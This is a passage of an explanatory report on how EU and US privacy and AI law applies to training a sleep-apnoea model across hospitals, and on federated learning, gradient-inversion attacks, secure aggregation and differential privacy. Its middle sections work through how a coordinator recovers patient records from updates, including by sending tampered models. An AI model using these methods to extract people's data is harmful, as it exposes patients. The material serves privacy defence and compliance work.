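# What the GDPR, the EU AI Act, the CCPA and HIPAA require when personal data trains a model, and what federated learning and differential privacy satisfy

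## Which law applies to whose data

During training, a machine-learning model learns patterns from examples so that it can apply them to new cases. Many useful examples are records about people, such as hospital files or a phone's sleep log. Four laws govern most training on such records in Europe and the United States. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any use of personal data, and the AI Act regulates AI products. California has the California Consumer Privacy Act (CCPA). The Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act of 1996 (HIPAA), a US federal law, protects medical records.

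Whether the GDPR applies depends mostly on where an organisation operates or where the people whose data it uses are. The AI Act depends on where the product goes on sale. The CCPA depends on whether the people live in California and how large the business is, and HIPAA depends on what kind of organisation holds the record. One project can therefore fall under all four laws, with different duties for each participant.

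### Who owns the data

Each of the four laws limits what organisations may do with data about people, and the three privacy laws also give people rights against those organisations, but none makes people the owners of the data. The European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives its subject as the "protection of natural persons with regard to the processing of personal data", so it governs how data is handled rather than who owns it. An owner can normally refuse any use of a thing, whereas the GDPR sometimes lets an organisation use personal data without the person's consent, for example on the ground of legitimate interest. A Californian can ask a business to delete personal information, but the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Frequently Asked Questions* list many reasons for which the business may refuse, including legal obligations and certain compatible internal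 uses.

HIPAA's privacy rules deal with access and do not clearly address ownership, according to the Massachusetts Bar Association's *Big data small data value and monetizing medical records*. State laws on ownership vary. In Florida the health provider owns the physical record, and some states have no clear rule. New Hampshire is the exception, with a statute that says medical information in a provider's records is "deemed to be the property of the patient" (New Hampshire General Court, *Medical Records, Patient Information, and the Health Information Organization Corporation*). This has less practical effect than the wording suggests, because the same section does not mention a right to sell the information or to a share of what others earn from it. It does entitle patients to a copy, limit the copying charge and forbid the use of identifiable information for sales or marketing without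 written authorisation.

So even if a hospital claims to own its records, a license from the hospital gives someone training a model no more freedom to use them than privacy law gave the hospital.

### The GDPR

The GDPR binds controllers and processors. A controller decides why and how to use personal data; a processor handles it on the controller's behalf. Organisations that make those decisions together are joint controllers. Personal data means any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, so a file with the names removed may still be personal data. Health data belongs to the special categories, which no one may use unless an additional exception applies.

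Under Article 3 of the GDPR, an organisation with an establishment in the EU must comply "regardless of whether the processing takes place in the Union or not". An organisation outside the EU must comply when it offers goods or services to people there or monitors their behaviour, and ISW Legal's *Territorial scope* adds that it may then need to appoint a representative in the EU. Protection does not depend on citizenship, so the GDPR covers an American patient in a Lyon hospital but ordinarily not a French tourist in a San Diego hospital.

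Each member state has a supervisory authority that investigates complaints, can order an organisation to stop using data or erase it, and can impose fines. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches of the basic principles, people's rights or the rules on sending data abroad. The maximum is half that for most breaches of organisational duties. Member states decide whether their authorities can fine public bodies, including public hospitals. People can also sue for compensation. The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, but they are not yet law. Osborne Clarke's *General Data Protection Regulation and Digital Omnibus* (2025) marks them up article by article.

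### The AI Act

The AI Act is product regulation. It applies mainly to providers, the organisations that develop an AI system or model, or have it developed, and put it on the market under their own name. It also binds deployers, the organisations that use an AI system in their professional work. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes four levels of risk, from banned practices to systems with minimal or no risk. The heaviest duties short of a ban fall on high-risk systems, including rules on training data whether or not the data is personal.

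The European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, updated October 2026) describes a product safety route by which an AI system can become high-risk. It covers AI that is a safety component of a regulated product, or is itself such a product, if the product needs an independent assessment before sale. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, confirms that both the AI Act and the product's own safety law then apply. It also lets the Commission exempt products from particular AI Act requirements where the product law already gives equal protection.

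The AI Act applies to a provider outside the EU if it puts a system on the EU market or if people in the EU use the system's output. National market surveillance authorities enforce most of the Act, while the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Fines reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for banned practices, and €15 million or 3% for breaches of the high-risk duties. Large companies face the higher of the two figures, and small and medium-sized ones the lower. A medium-sized company with a turnover of €30 million would thus risk at most €900,000 for breaching the high-risk duties, compared with €20 million for a serious breach of the GDPR.

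Compliance with the AI Act does not replace compliance with the GDPR. Article 2(7), in the amended wording given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, provides that the Act "shall not affect Regulation (EU) 2016/679" (the GDPR), except as provided in Article 4a, on using sensitive data to find and correct bias, and Article 59, on supervised test environments (sandboxes). *Recital 10* adds that people keep all their data protection rights. A provider whose training data meets every quality rule in the AI Act still needs a lawful ground under the GDPR to use it.

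### The CCPA

California's law binds for-profit businesses that do business in the state, collect residents' personal information and determine why and how to process it. That last test closely resembles the GDPR's test for a controller. A business must also meet one of three thresholds, which the California Privacy Protection Agency gives as follows:

- gross annual revenue of $26.625 million or more in the preceding calendar year;
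- buying, selling or sharing the personal information of 100,000 or more Californian residents or households;
- earning at least half of annual revenue from selling or sharing such information.

The revenue figure has applied since January 2025. The law firm Jackson Lewis notes that the amounts change every odd-numbered year. The statute, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, requires the agency to post the new amounts by 15 January, so a business near the threshold would need to check again in January 2027. Service providers, the CCPA's rough counterpart to processors, have separate duties. The law mostly does not cover nonprofits and government agencies.

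Under the CCPA, personal information is anything that identifies a consumer or household or could reasonably be linked to one, including inferences about a person's preferences. The definition excludes publicly available information. Employees and job applicants count as consumers. The law covers California residents even while they are temporarily out of state, and it can apply to companies with no premises in California.

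Health records are the largest gap in the CCPA's coverage. Under section 1798.146 of California's Civil Code, which FindLaw reproduces, the CCPA does not apply to protected health information (PHI) that a HIPAA-covered organisation or its contractor collects. PHI is identifiable health information held by an organisation that HIPAA covers. The exemption also covers patient data de-identified to HIPAA's standard, but the data loses that status if anyone re-identifies it. Hospitals are not fully exempt, because marketing lists, web tracking data and employee information often stay under the CCPA, according to Bloomberg Law's *California Harmonizes CCPA, HIPAA, but Providers Still Face Obligations*.

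The California Privacy Protection Agency and the state's Attorney General both enforce the CCPA. Voters created the agency in 2020, and it now goes by CalPrivacy, according to its *Laws & Regulations* page. *Cal. Civ. Code § 1798.155* sets administrative fines of up to $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional or knowingly involves children under 16, and adjusts both amounts for inflation. The lower amount rose to $2,663 in January 2025, according to Orrick's *California Privacy Protection Agency increases fines and penalties for 2025* (2024). The higher amount is now $7,988, according to *The Escalating Costs of California's New Privacy Mandates* (2026) by Adapt Agency, a marketing firm, and that figure is consistent with the same rate of increase.

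CCPA penalties have no overall cap. If a regulator counted 10,000 affected consumers as 10,000 violations, the maximum would be $26.6 million, or $79.9 million for intentional conduct. Actual sums have been far lower. Hertz agreed to pay $1.55 million in November 2026, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026). In October, Lyft settled for $1.8 million over allegations that its app gave users no way to opt out of the sale of their information, according to the California Attorney General's *Privacy Rights Can't Be Left in the Rearview* (2026). Individuals can sue only over certain data breaches, for up to $799 per person per incident.

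### HIPAA

HIPAA binds health insurers, medical claims clearinghouses, and health providers that bill electronically, which it calls covered entities, and their business associates. A business associate is a contractor that "creates, receives, maintains, or transmits" protected health information (PHI) on a covered entity's behalf (California HealthCare Foundation, 2017), and the term includes subcontractors. The same heart-rate reading can be PHI in a hospital's system but have no HIPAA protection in a fitness app that the patient downloaded independently. HIPAA does not cover data de-identified to its standard.

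HIPAA's duties apply to the organisation, and the law has no equivalent of the GDPR's Article 3 on territorial scope. A US hospital therefore remains responsible for records it stores on servers abroad, and an EU hospital does not become subject to HIPAA by treating an American visitor.

The Office for Civil Rights, part of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), enforces the privacy and security rules. HHS's *Annual Civil Monetary Penalties Inflation Adjustment* (2026) sets four tiers of penalties based on fault. The lowest starts at $145 and covers violations that the organisation could not reasonably have known about. The maximum in each of the first three tiers is $73,011 per violation. The fourth, for wilful neglect not corrected within 30 days, carries penalties of $73,011 to $2,190,294. The regulation also sets a yearly cap of $2,190,294 in every tier, but the office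 has applied lower caps to the first three since 2019. HIPAA Guide's *HHS Increases Civil Monetary Penalty Amounts for 2025* lists those lower caps as $36,506, $146,053 and $365,052. The federal government cancelled the inflation increase due in 2026, as Verisk's *The Office of Management and Budget Cancels CMPs Inflation Adjustments for 2026* reports, so these amounts still apply. Patients cannot sue under HIPAA itself, but prosecutors can bring criminal charges for knowing misuse.

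### Federated learning and differential privacy

Federated learning trains one model on data that several organisations hold, without collecting the data in one place. A coordinator sends each organisation a copy of the current model. Each organisation trains its copy on its own records, on its own computers, and sends back only an update, which is the change in the model's internal numbers. The coordinator averages the updates to improve the model, then sends out the new version for another round, often many times. The updates can still contain traces of the records used to compute them, so many projects add secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that lets the coordinator see only the sum of the updates.

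Differential privacy limits how much a computation's result can change when one person's data is added or removed. During training, the software caps each contribution's effect on the model and then adds random noise. Someone who studies the finished model should then learn almost the same things whether or not a particular patient took part. This makes membership inference, an attempt to tell whether a given person's data was in the training set, less effective. Epsilon and delta measure the strength of the guarantee, and smaller values protect better but usually make the model less accurate. The guarantee can cover one record, one person or one organisation, and a patient with forty nights of recordings gets much less protection if it covers only a single night. The model can still learn general facts, such as that heavy snorers run a higher risk, and apply them to a snorer who was never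 in the data.

### The running example

In this invented example, a Californian company wants to build a model that estimates a person's risk of sleep apnoea, a disorder in which breathing repeatedly stops during sleep. It will coordinate the training and plans to sell the model in the EU as medical software, but has no office there. Six organisations each hold data on 10,000 people: three hospitals in the EU, two hospitals in California, and a Californian company that runs a sleep-tracking app and has $40 million in annual revenue. The app's users all live in California, and their recordings come directly from their phones, with no data from doctors or insurers.

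Each EU hospital is a controller of its patients' records under the GDPR. The hospitals are not providers under the AI Act because they do not put the model on the market, but they would become deployers if they later bought the software and used it on patients. They may also need a written agreement with the provider. The amended Article 25(4) requires one between the provider of a high-risk system and any third party that supplies tools, services or processes used in it, and a hospital that computes model updates is arguably such a third party.

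The two Californian hospitals are covered entities under HIPAA, and the patient records they would train on are PHI, so the CCPA does not apply to those records. It may still apply to other data, such as a marketing list, if a hospital is run for profit and meets a CCPA threshold. Both hospitals must also comply with California's medical confidentiality statute, described on the *Federal and State Health Laws* page of the state's Center for Data Insights and Innovation. The GDPR does not apply to their records because the hospitals and the coordinator all operate in California.

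HIPAA does not apply to the app company, which is not a health provider or an insurer and does no work for one. Its $40 million in revenue is enough to make it a business under the CCPA, even though its 10,000 users fall far short of the headcount threshold. California's medical confidentiality statute can treat some health apps as health providers, and data under that statute is exempt from the CCPA. The example assumes the app is a general wellness product that the statute does not cover.

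The coordinator has the most roles. Under the AI Act it is the provider, and its system is almost certainly high-risk through the product safety route, because the EU's medical device rules normally require an independent certifier to review software that informs a diagnosis. The high-risk duties for such products start on 2 August 2028 and apply to the whole training set, including the Californian records that the GDPR does not cover.

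The coordinator's position under the GDPR is harder to settle. It looks like a controller, probably jointly with the EU hospitals, because it chooses the purpose (a product to sell) and much of the method, such as which measurements the model uses. This could be so even if it never sees a patient's file, since the EU's Court of Justice has accepted joint control by a party with no access to the data. It would be a processor only if it trained the model on the hospitals' instructions and for their purposes. But without an EU office, it falls under Article 3 only if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour. It sells to hospitals, not patients, and lawyers could argue either way about whether learning from stored overnight recordings counts as monitoring. In either case, the GDPR restricts any transfer of personal data to California, so the hospitals will usually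 need a contract that binds the company to EU standards. The prudent course is to plan as if the GDPR applied to the coordinator directly.

In California, the coordinator is a business associate if it handles PHI on the hospitals' behalf, for instance by running the training software inside their systems. That label fits awkwardly if the training produces the coordinator's own commercial product. The label also depends on whether the updates the coordinator receives still count as PHI. The coordinator is the app company's service provider if a contract limits it to the app company's purposes. Otherwise it is a third party, and the app's users have more rights to object.

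| Party | GDPR | AI Act | CCPA | HIPAA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three EU hospitals | Controllers | Deployers if they use the finished software | No | No |
| Two Californian hospitals | No | No role as provider | Not for PHI; possibly for other data | Covered entities |
| Sleep-tracking app company | No, while it has no EU users | No role as provider | Business | No |
| Coordinating company | Probably joint controller; direct reach uncertain | Provider of a high-risk system | Service provider or third party | Business associate if it handles PHI for the hospitals |

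## Setting up federated learning and measuring what it leaks

In the running example, the coordinating company receives model updates, never sleep recordings, but an update can contain enough detail for someone to rebuild the records used to compute it. How much an update reveals depends on the model type, how much training each organisation does before sending it, and whether the coordinator is honest.

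### One round of federated averaging

The standard method is federated averaging, which McMahan and colleagues at Google published in 2017. Before training can start, the six organisations must put their data into a common format, with the same inputs for each person in the same units. The company builds a starting model, and each round then runs as follows.

1. The company sends the current model to all six organisations.
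2. Each organisation runs its copy on a small batch of its own records and measures the error. Its software works out the gradient, a list showing how the error would change if each number in the model rose slightly, and shifts every number a little in the direction that reduces the error.
3. The organisation repeats this with fresh batches. With 100 people per batch, one pass through 10,000 people takes 100 of these local steps.
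4. It subtracts the model it received from the model it now has. The difference is its update, which it sends to the company.
5. The company takes a weighted average of the six updates and adds it to the old model.

With Δ for an organisation's update and p for its share of the average, step 5 is:

new model = old model + p₁Δ₁ + p₂Δ₂ + p₃Δ₃ + p₄Δ₄ + p₅Δ₅ + p₆Δ₆

The shares add up to 1. They are typically equal or proportional to the amount of data each organisation has, according to Diana, Xu and colleagues (2026) in *No More Guessing*. Each organisation here has data on 10,000 people, so both rules give a share of one sixth. Suppose one number in the model is 0.40. The EU hospitals send changes of +0.06, +0.02 and +0.04, the Californian hospitals send +0.03 and −0.01, and the app company sends +0.10. The average change is +0.04, so the new value is 0.44.

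If hospital patients had one night of data each and app users had forty, counting recordings instead of people would give the app company a share of 89% (400,000 of 450,000 recordings). The new value would be about 0.49, and the model would mostly reflect people who track their sleep by phone.

In FedSGD, a simpler variant, each organisation skips the repeated local training and sends a single gradient computed on one batch. Much of the research on attacks assumes FedSGD, because a single gradient is easier to decode than the result of many training steps.

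### A few institutions or millions of phones

Federated learning is called cross-silo when the participants are a few organisations, and cross-device when they are phones or other personal devices. In a cross-device system, only a fraction of the devices take part in each round, and a given phone may take part only once. In a cross-silo system, the same participants take part throughout.

Neither training across phones nor training across hospitals is safer in every respect. A phone's update usually concerns one person, while a hospital's combines data from thousands of patients. But a hospital that takes part in every round gives an attacker many chances to learn about the same records, and some of the strongest attacks need about ten rounds with the same participant.

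The running example is cross-silo. The app company already stores its users' recordings and joins as one participant. It could instead leave the recordings on the users' phones and have each of the 10,000 phones train separately. The company would then not need a central store of sleep data, but each update would be computed from one user's data.

### How an update gives away a record

The simplest leak can be exploited using only division. A neuron, the basic unit of a neural network, multiplies each input by a weight, then adds up the results and a number called the bias. In the most common design, it outputs the total if positive and zero otherwise.

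A small increase in a neuron's bias raises its total by the same amount, while the same increase in a weight raises the total by that amount times the weight's input. So whenever the neuron is active, the gradient for each weight equals the gradient for the bias multiplied by that weight's input.

Suppose an invented patient has the inputs (63, 1, 140), for age 63, sex coded as 1 and a systolic blood pressure of 140. If the bias gradient is 0.2, the weight gradients are 0.2 × 63 = 12.6, 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and 0.2 × 140 = 28. The coordinator receives all four gradients, so it can recover the patient's exact record by dividing each weight gradient by 0.2.

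Sending the model's change after one training step instead of the gradient does not prevent the leak. With plain gradient descent, that change is the gradient multiplied by a fixed step size, which cancels out in the division.

### What batches and extra steps change

If the batch contains two patients, their gradients add up. Suppose the second patient is (45, 0, 120) with a bias gradient of 0.3. The neuron's combined weight gradients are then (26.1, 0.2, 64) and its bias gradient is 0.5. Dividing the weight gradients by the bias gradient gives (52.2, 0.4, 128), a blend that matches neither patient. If the model errs in opposite directions for the two patients, the blend may not look plausible. For example, bias gradients of 0.2 and −0.1 give (81, 2, 160), which has an invalid sex code of 2.

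This protection fails if some other neuron is active for only one of the two patients. That patient's record, (63, 1, 140), can then be recovered exactly from that neuron's gradient. The coordinator finds the patient's diagnosis by trying each possible answer and keeping the one that fits the gradient. Because it also knows the model, it can then compute the patient's contribution to the first neuron's gradient, which is (12.6, 0.2, 28). Subtracting this from (26.1, 0.2, 64) leaves (13.5, 0, 36), and dividing by the remaining 0.3 gives the other patient's record, (45, 0, 120).

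Extra local steps also make the update harder to trace back to the training data. Each step changes the model, so the next gradient comes from a slightly different one, and the update is the sum of all these gradients. Wang and Li (2025) write in *Hear No Evil* that several steps "dramatically increase gradient confusion".

### What the attacks of 2025 and 2026 recovered

Research on these attacks grew quickly from 2019, when Zhu, Liu and Han published *Deep Leakage from Gradients*. Their method starts from a random guess at the record, computes the gradient the guess would produce, and adjusts the guess until that gradient matches the shared one. It worked on small, simple networks. By 2023, Boenisch and colleagues had recovered about half of a batch of 100 records by using the division method with a coordinator that tampered with the model.

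The subtraction trick raised that figure sharply. *Cascading Gradient Inversion via LT-Code Inspired Peeling in Federated Learning* (Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi, 2026) tested it on a single FedSGD gradient from a two-layer network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. A coordinator that followed the rules and only inspected the gradient recovered 99.7% of the photographs in a batch of 64, 94.7% in a batch of 128 and 17.5% in a batch of 256. On motion-sensor data from phones, the closest of the eight datasets to what the app company holds, it recovered 100%, 47.5% and 11.5% at the same batch sizes. *SPEAR++* (2025), the previous best attack by a rule-following coordinator, handled batches of at most about 65 on a network of the same width.

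These figures come from a small network with random starting weights, so they apply best to the first round of training. The unusual images in a batch tended to be recovered first, because they activate neurons that few others do. If the same holds for medical data, patients with rare conditions are the most exposed.

A dishonest coordinator can do more, as Diana and colleagues showed on tables of census records, using a network with 1,000 neurons in its first layer. The coordinator gives all these neurons the same weights but different biases, so that each is active for slightly more records than the one before. Subtracting one neuron's gradient from the next neuron's isolates the records that activate only the second. The coordinator narrows the gaps between biases round by round until each gap holds a single record. It recovered all 2,048 records in 11 rounds, and one more round confirmed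 that they were correct. The previous best method needed 20 rounds, even with a hint about how close together the records were.

That test used one gradient per round. In a second test, the participant held 1,024 records and took several training steps on them before sending its update. After 30 rounds, the attack had recovered about 800 to 860 records with two to four local steps, 560 to 650 with eight, and 259 with forty. More local training reduced the leak, but at forty steps the attack still recovered a quarter of the records and also produced a few false ones.

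Attacks on images and text have improved too. After 250 local steps, the images reconstructed in *NL-SME* (2025) scored 23.94 decibels on a standard measure of similarity to the original, compared with about 18 for earlier methods. The typical pixel error fell from about 12% of the brightness range to about 6%. *SOMP* (Li and Li, 2026) rebuilt training sentences from language models' updates, and still recovered some meaningful text when a single gradient mixed 128 samples.

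The main evidence that these attacks often fail comes from *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (Valadi, Beerens and colleagues, 2025), which tested the guess-and-adjust method on a range of modern image models. The conditions favoured the attacker, with batches of a single image and known labels, for example, but the attacker did not have a model trained in advance on similar images, which can make such attacks considerably stronger. The attack recovered a partly recognisable picture from only one of five current designs trained on full-size photographs, and nothing from three object detectors trained in the normal way. Two versions of the same network differed only in the order of operations within each block, yet one leaked and the other did not.

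Valadi and colleagues leave out dishonest coordinators, partly because a participant can detect the tampering by inspecting the model or its gradients. But Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Aegis*, assume that a hospital cannot reliably tell a maliciously crafted model from a legitimate one. Each position is partly right. The census attack gives a whole layer of neurons identical weights, which is easy to spot on inspection. Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's tampering mostly alters the biases, which is harder to notice.

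Valadi and colleagues also say that their results may not carry over to other kinds of data. In the running example, a small network that reads a table of ages, blood pressures and oxygen levels is the type that the division method attacks, while a large model that reads raw overnight signals, trained for hundreds of local steps, would be much harder to decode. Sweden's privacy authority has already considered the risk for tabular data. Two Swedish healthcare providers used federated learning to predict which heart-failure patients would return to hospital, and the authority concluded that the models they exchanged might expose sensitive information. According to Valadi and colleagues, the project was not extended, though Swedish regulators have since become more open to federated learning.

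### Secure aggregation

Most of these attacks start from one participant's update. Secure aggregation hides each update by having participants add random numbers, called masks, that cancel out in the total.

Suppose the three EU hospitals, A, B and C, want to add up their updates to one number in the model, which are 5, 3 and 4. Each pair secretly agrees on a random mask, which one hospital adds to its update and the other subtracts. A and B agree on 20, A and C on −6, and B and C on 11.

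| Hospital | Update | Masks | Sends |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | +20 − 6 | 19 |
| B | 3 | −20 + 11 | −6 |
| C | 4 | +6 − 11 | −1 |
| Total | 12 | 0 | 12 |

The coordinator sees 19, −6 and −1. It learns nothing about the individual updates from these values, but it can add them to get the correct total of 12. For a weighted average, each hospital multiplies its update by its share before adding the masks. Real systems draw the masks from a very large range, so a masked value looks like any other random number.

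If hospital C loses its connection after the masks are set, the coordinator gets 19 − 6 = 13 instead of A and B's true total of 8. Practical protocols therefore split the secrets used to generate each mask among the participants, so that if one drops out, enough of the others can together remove its masks.

Secure aggregation also weakens passive attacks, because the coordinator sees only the sum of the organisations' gradients. If six organisations each compute one gradient on 64 records, that sum is equivalent to a gradient from a single batch of 384. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's tests, which did not include secure aggregation, a rule-following coordinator recovered 99.7% of photographs from a batch of 64 but only 7% to 9% from batches of 350 to 400. With secure aggregation, the coordinator also would not know which organisation a recovered record came from.

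Masks leave the sum and the finished model visible, and either can be used to tell whether a particular person's data was in the training set. Masks also do nothing about what the model has memorised.

Participants can also collude with the coordinator. If B and C tell it their updates, it can subtract 3 and 4 from 12 to get A's update. With six organisations, the other five would all have to cooperate, or fewer if the protocol lets a smaller group unlock the masks of a participant that drops out. A participant may also attack alone by sending malicious updates to reconstruct other people's data. *Byzantine Outside, Curious Inside* (2025) analyses this attack and finds that the reconstruction is more accurate while the model is still poorly trained.

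The most serious gap is a dishonest coordinator. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks in which the coordinator sends everyone except the target a model whose relevant neurons are never active. Those participants' gradients are zero, so the sum is the target's update alone. Participants can defeat this version by comparing fingerprints of the models they received, but that check does not help if everyone gets the same crafted model. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, a dishonest coordinator with no sample of the participants' data recovered 82% of the photographs in a batch of 400, about the size that six organisations with 64 records each would produce.

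### What the European and Spanish authorities concluded

In June 2025 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, and Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) published a joint *TechDispatch* on federated learning (AEPD, 2025). They present it as a factual description of the technology, and it does not commit the EDPS to a policy position.

The two authorities see several benefits in keeping raw data where it is. This supports the GDPR's principle of data minimisation, although each organisation still uses as much data locally as before. Each controller can see more clearly who uses its data and for what, and can manage consent more easily. Keeping sensitive data in place also makes it easier to show in an impact assessment that the project is proportionate. Because there is no central store, a single breach is very unlikely to expose everyone's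 data.

The first risk they list is that an attacker could obtain the updates from a participant's computers, in transit or at the coordinator. Models that have just been trained locally are especially likely to reveal their training data. Every organisation needs adequate security, since attackers can target the weakest participant. Data quality is harder to check and bias is harder to find because nobody can compare the six organisations' records side by side. Participants can also damage the model by sending poisoned updates.

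The authorities ask controllers to assess, when they design the system, whether anyone could extract information about a person from the updates, and to do the same for the finished model. They warn against assuming that either is anonymous, a question that has its own legal test. They suggest four technical safeguards:

- encryption of the data that participants store;
- secure aggregation or related cryptography;
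- trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that shield data even from the computer's owner;
- differential privacy.

Organisations still need ordinary security measures, because no privacy-enhancing technology is a complete solution. They should also tell people about the risk that someone could reconstruct their data.

The authorities wrote in the 2025 document that reconstruction works for only a fraction of the training data and in most cases may not be possible. That is still fair for large models and long local training, but the 2026 attacks recovered every record from small networks trained on tabular data. An assessment that relies on the 2025 wording could therefore be too optimistic.

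### How accurate multi-hospital models are

In comparisons on real patient records, a federated model usually does about as well as one trained on pooled data. It also usually does better than the models that single hospitals train alone, by margins that vary widely.

Three comparisons date from 2026. *Federated Learning Performance Depends on Site Variation in Global HIV Data Consortia* covers four outcomes, including death within a year, for 22,234 people with HIV at six sites in five countries. Federated models came close to pooled training on all four, but some sites gained much more than others, depending on their size and how much their patients differed from those at other sites. *Privacy-preserving federated prediction of health outcomes using multi-center survey data* uses a registry of 9,648 patients in five Danish regions and a survey of 46,570 people in 27 countries. *Federated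 CT foundation models for multi-center detection of lymph node metastasis*, which uses scans of patients with pancreatic cancer, has the poorest results of the three.

One of the two comparisons from late 2025, *Simulating Federated Learning to Enable Multi‐Hospital Collaboration for Lumbopelvic Alignment Estimation*, is a simulation using a model that measures spine and pelvis angles on images from several hospitals. The table gives local, pooled and federated results from three of these studies.

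| Data | Measure | Trained locally | Pooled data | Federated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish patient registry | Share of variation explained (higher is better) | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Survey in 27 countries | Ranking accuracy, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Pancreatic cancer scans, Berlin test set | Balanced accuracy, where 0.5 is chance | 0.39 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Pelvic angle, one of the smaller hospitals | Average error in degrees (lower is better) | 11.1 | 5.2 | 5.4 |

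The Berlin result shows that federated learning cannot make up for data that are inadequate for the task. Even training on the pooled data barely beat chance. Plain federated averaging scored 0.48 because it flagged 95% of the patients whose cancer had spread but also every patient whose cancer had not.

The other 2025 comparison, *Federated learning for COVID-19 mortality prediction in a multicentric sample* (Wichmann, Bigoto and Chiavegatto Filho, 2025), used records of 17,022 patients at 21 Brazilian hospitals. On the same ranking measure, where 0.5 is chance, federation added an average of 0.06 for a neural network, 0.05 for a random forest (a method that combines many decision trees) and 0.002 for logistic regression, a much simpler model. The substantial gains were concentrated in hospitals with fewer than 500 patients.

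The six organisations in the running example have data on 10,000 people each, so they would probably benefit mainly from more varied data, such as records from patients on two continents and app users who have never seen a sleep doctor. That variety can also make the averaged model fit some sites badly. Running a federation between live hospital systems brings practical problems that an accuracy score doesn't measure, such as sites that are slow or drop out partway.

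### Choices to make at the start

The company is the obvious choice to coordinate the training because it designs the model and will answer for its quality as the provider under the AI Act. But it would then both write the model and receive the updates, which is what a dishonest coordinator needs to extract training data. The hospitals could instead ask a university or a contractor to average the updates, and review the company's model before training starts. That adds cost and another contract, and it protects the hospitals only as long as the company and whoever runs the averaging do not collude. It also leaves open who is responsible under the GDPR.

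The organisations could also exchange models directly, without a coordinator. No single party then sees everything, but each sees what its neighbours send, and masks do not fully protect the data here either. *When Topology Betrays Privacy* (2026) describes attacks that reconstruct data in such networks despite secure aggregation.

**Who receives the model.** Every organisation that trains needs the current version in each round, unless it trains inside a trusted execution environment that hides the model from it. Only the company needs the finished model, because it plans to sell it. The hospitals have a fair claim to a copy, since they helped make it and could test it on their own patients or adapt it to them. But each extra copy gives someone else the chance to probe the model for information about the people in the training data. As a compromise, the company could host the model and let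 the hospitals query it, which allows testing but makes the model's parameters harder to extract.

**Whether to add noise.** Noise can limit what the updates, their sum and the finished model reveal. If each organisation adds its own noise before sending anything, the protection does not depend on an honest coordinator. However, noise reduces accuracy. *A Unified Control Framework for Gradient Inversion Defense in Federated Learning* (Ren and Zhang, 2026) shows that, for a simplified class of models, the upper limit on the extra error grows with the square of the noise level, so doubling the noise quadruples that limit. A hospital that gains only 0.002 from joining could easily end up worse off.

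Some newer defences try to avoid that loss of accuracy. Ren and Zhang add noise only at right angles to the gradient, so that each step still reduces the error, and report a better balance of privacy and accuracy than existing methods on photographs and chest X-rays. In Zhang and colleagues' Aegis, each hospital generates artificial records and mixes their gradient into its update. Using 2,048 artificial images to hide batches of 64 real ones blocked three known attacks with little loss of accuracy. Aegis relies on attacks failing once a batch has more records than the first layer has neurons, but this is not a sharp cutoff. In Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi's attack, a dishonest coordinator with a sample of similar data still recovered 47% of a batch of 1,024 small photographs from 1,000 neurons.

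Both defences therefore depend on how particular attacks work, and a better attack could defeat them. Differential privacy reduces accuracy more, but its guarantee also holds against attacks not yet invented. For the six organisations, which have health data and a commercial coordinator, that is a strong reason to choose it and combine it with secure aggregation, which lets each of them add less noise.

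## Training with differential privacy and choosing its parameters

With differential privacy, the six organisations in the running example can calculate a limit on leakage before training starts, but that limit can be too loose to be of much use. How tight it is depends on epsilon (ε) and delta (δ), and on whether it covers a whole person or a single record. The organisations also have to decide who adds the noise and check that the software adds it correctly.

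### What epsilon and delta mean

Differentially private training is deliberately random, so running it twice on the same data produces two different models. Call the training procedure M. It satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if the following holds for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set S of possible results:

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

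- D might be the dataset with a certain patient in it, and D′ the same dataset without her.
- S can be any group of results, such as all the models that rate people like her as high-risk.
- Pr[M(D) ∈ S] is the probability that training on D produces one of those results.
- e^ε is the largest factor by which the two probabilities may differ (e is about 2.718). An ε of 0 allows no difference, an ε of 1 allows a factor of 2.7, and an ε of 8 allows a factor of 2,981.
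- δ is a small allowance for cases in which that factor does not hold.

Suppose training without the patient has a 10% chance of producing a model that rates people like her as high-risk. If ε is 1.26, the factor e^ε is about 3.5, so adding her data can raise that chance to at most about 35%. The rule also applies with D and D′ swapped, so her data cannot lower the chance below about 2.8%.

δ has to be small compared with one divided by the number of people. Near and Darais (2023), in *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explain why. A procedure that picked one person at random and published that person's record could still satisfy the definition if δ were above that level. For 60,000 people the level is about 0.000017.

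The guarantee also covers anything someone later computes from the finished model without going back to the patients' data. A hospital can therefore query the model as often as it likes without increasing the privacy loss, but further training on the same people's data adds to it.

### One step of DP-SGD

The standard training method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) set out the form most people still use. For simplicity, the steps below treat the 60,000 people as one dataset.

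1. **Sampling.** The software includes each person in the step with a probability of 1%, independently of everyone else. A batch has 600 people on average, and usually between 550 and 650.
2. **Individual gradients.** It computes a separate gradient for each person in the batch. Ordinary training needs only the batch's average.
3. **Clipping.** It measures the length of each gradient (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) and shrinks any that is longer than a limit, C. If C is 1, the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8). The gradient (0.3, 0.4) has length 0.5 and stays as it is.
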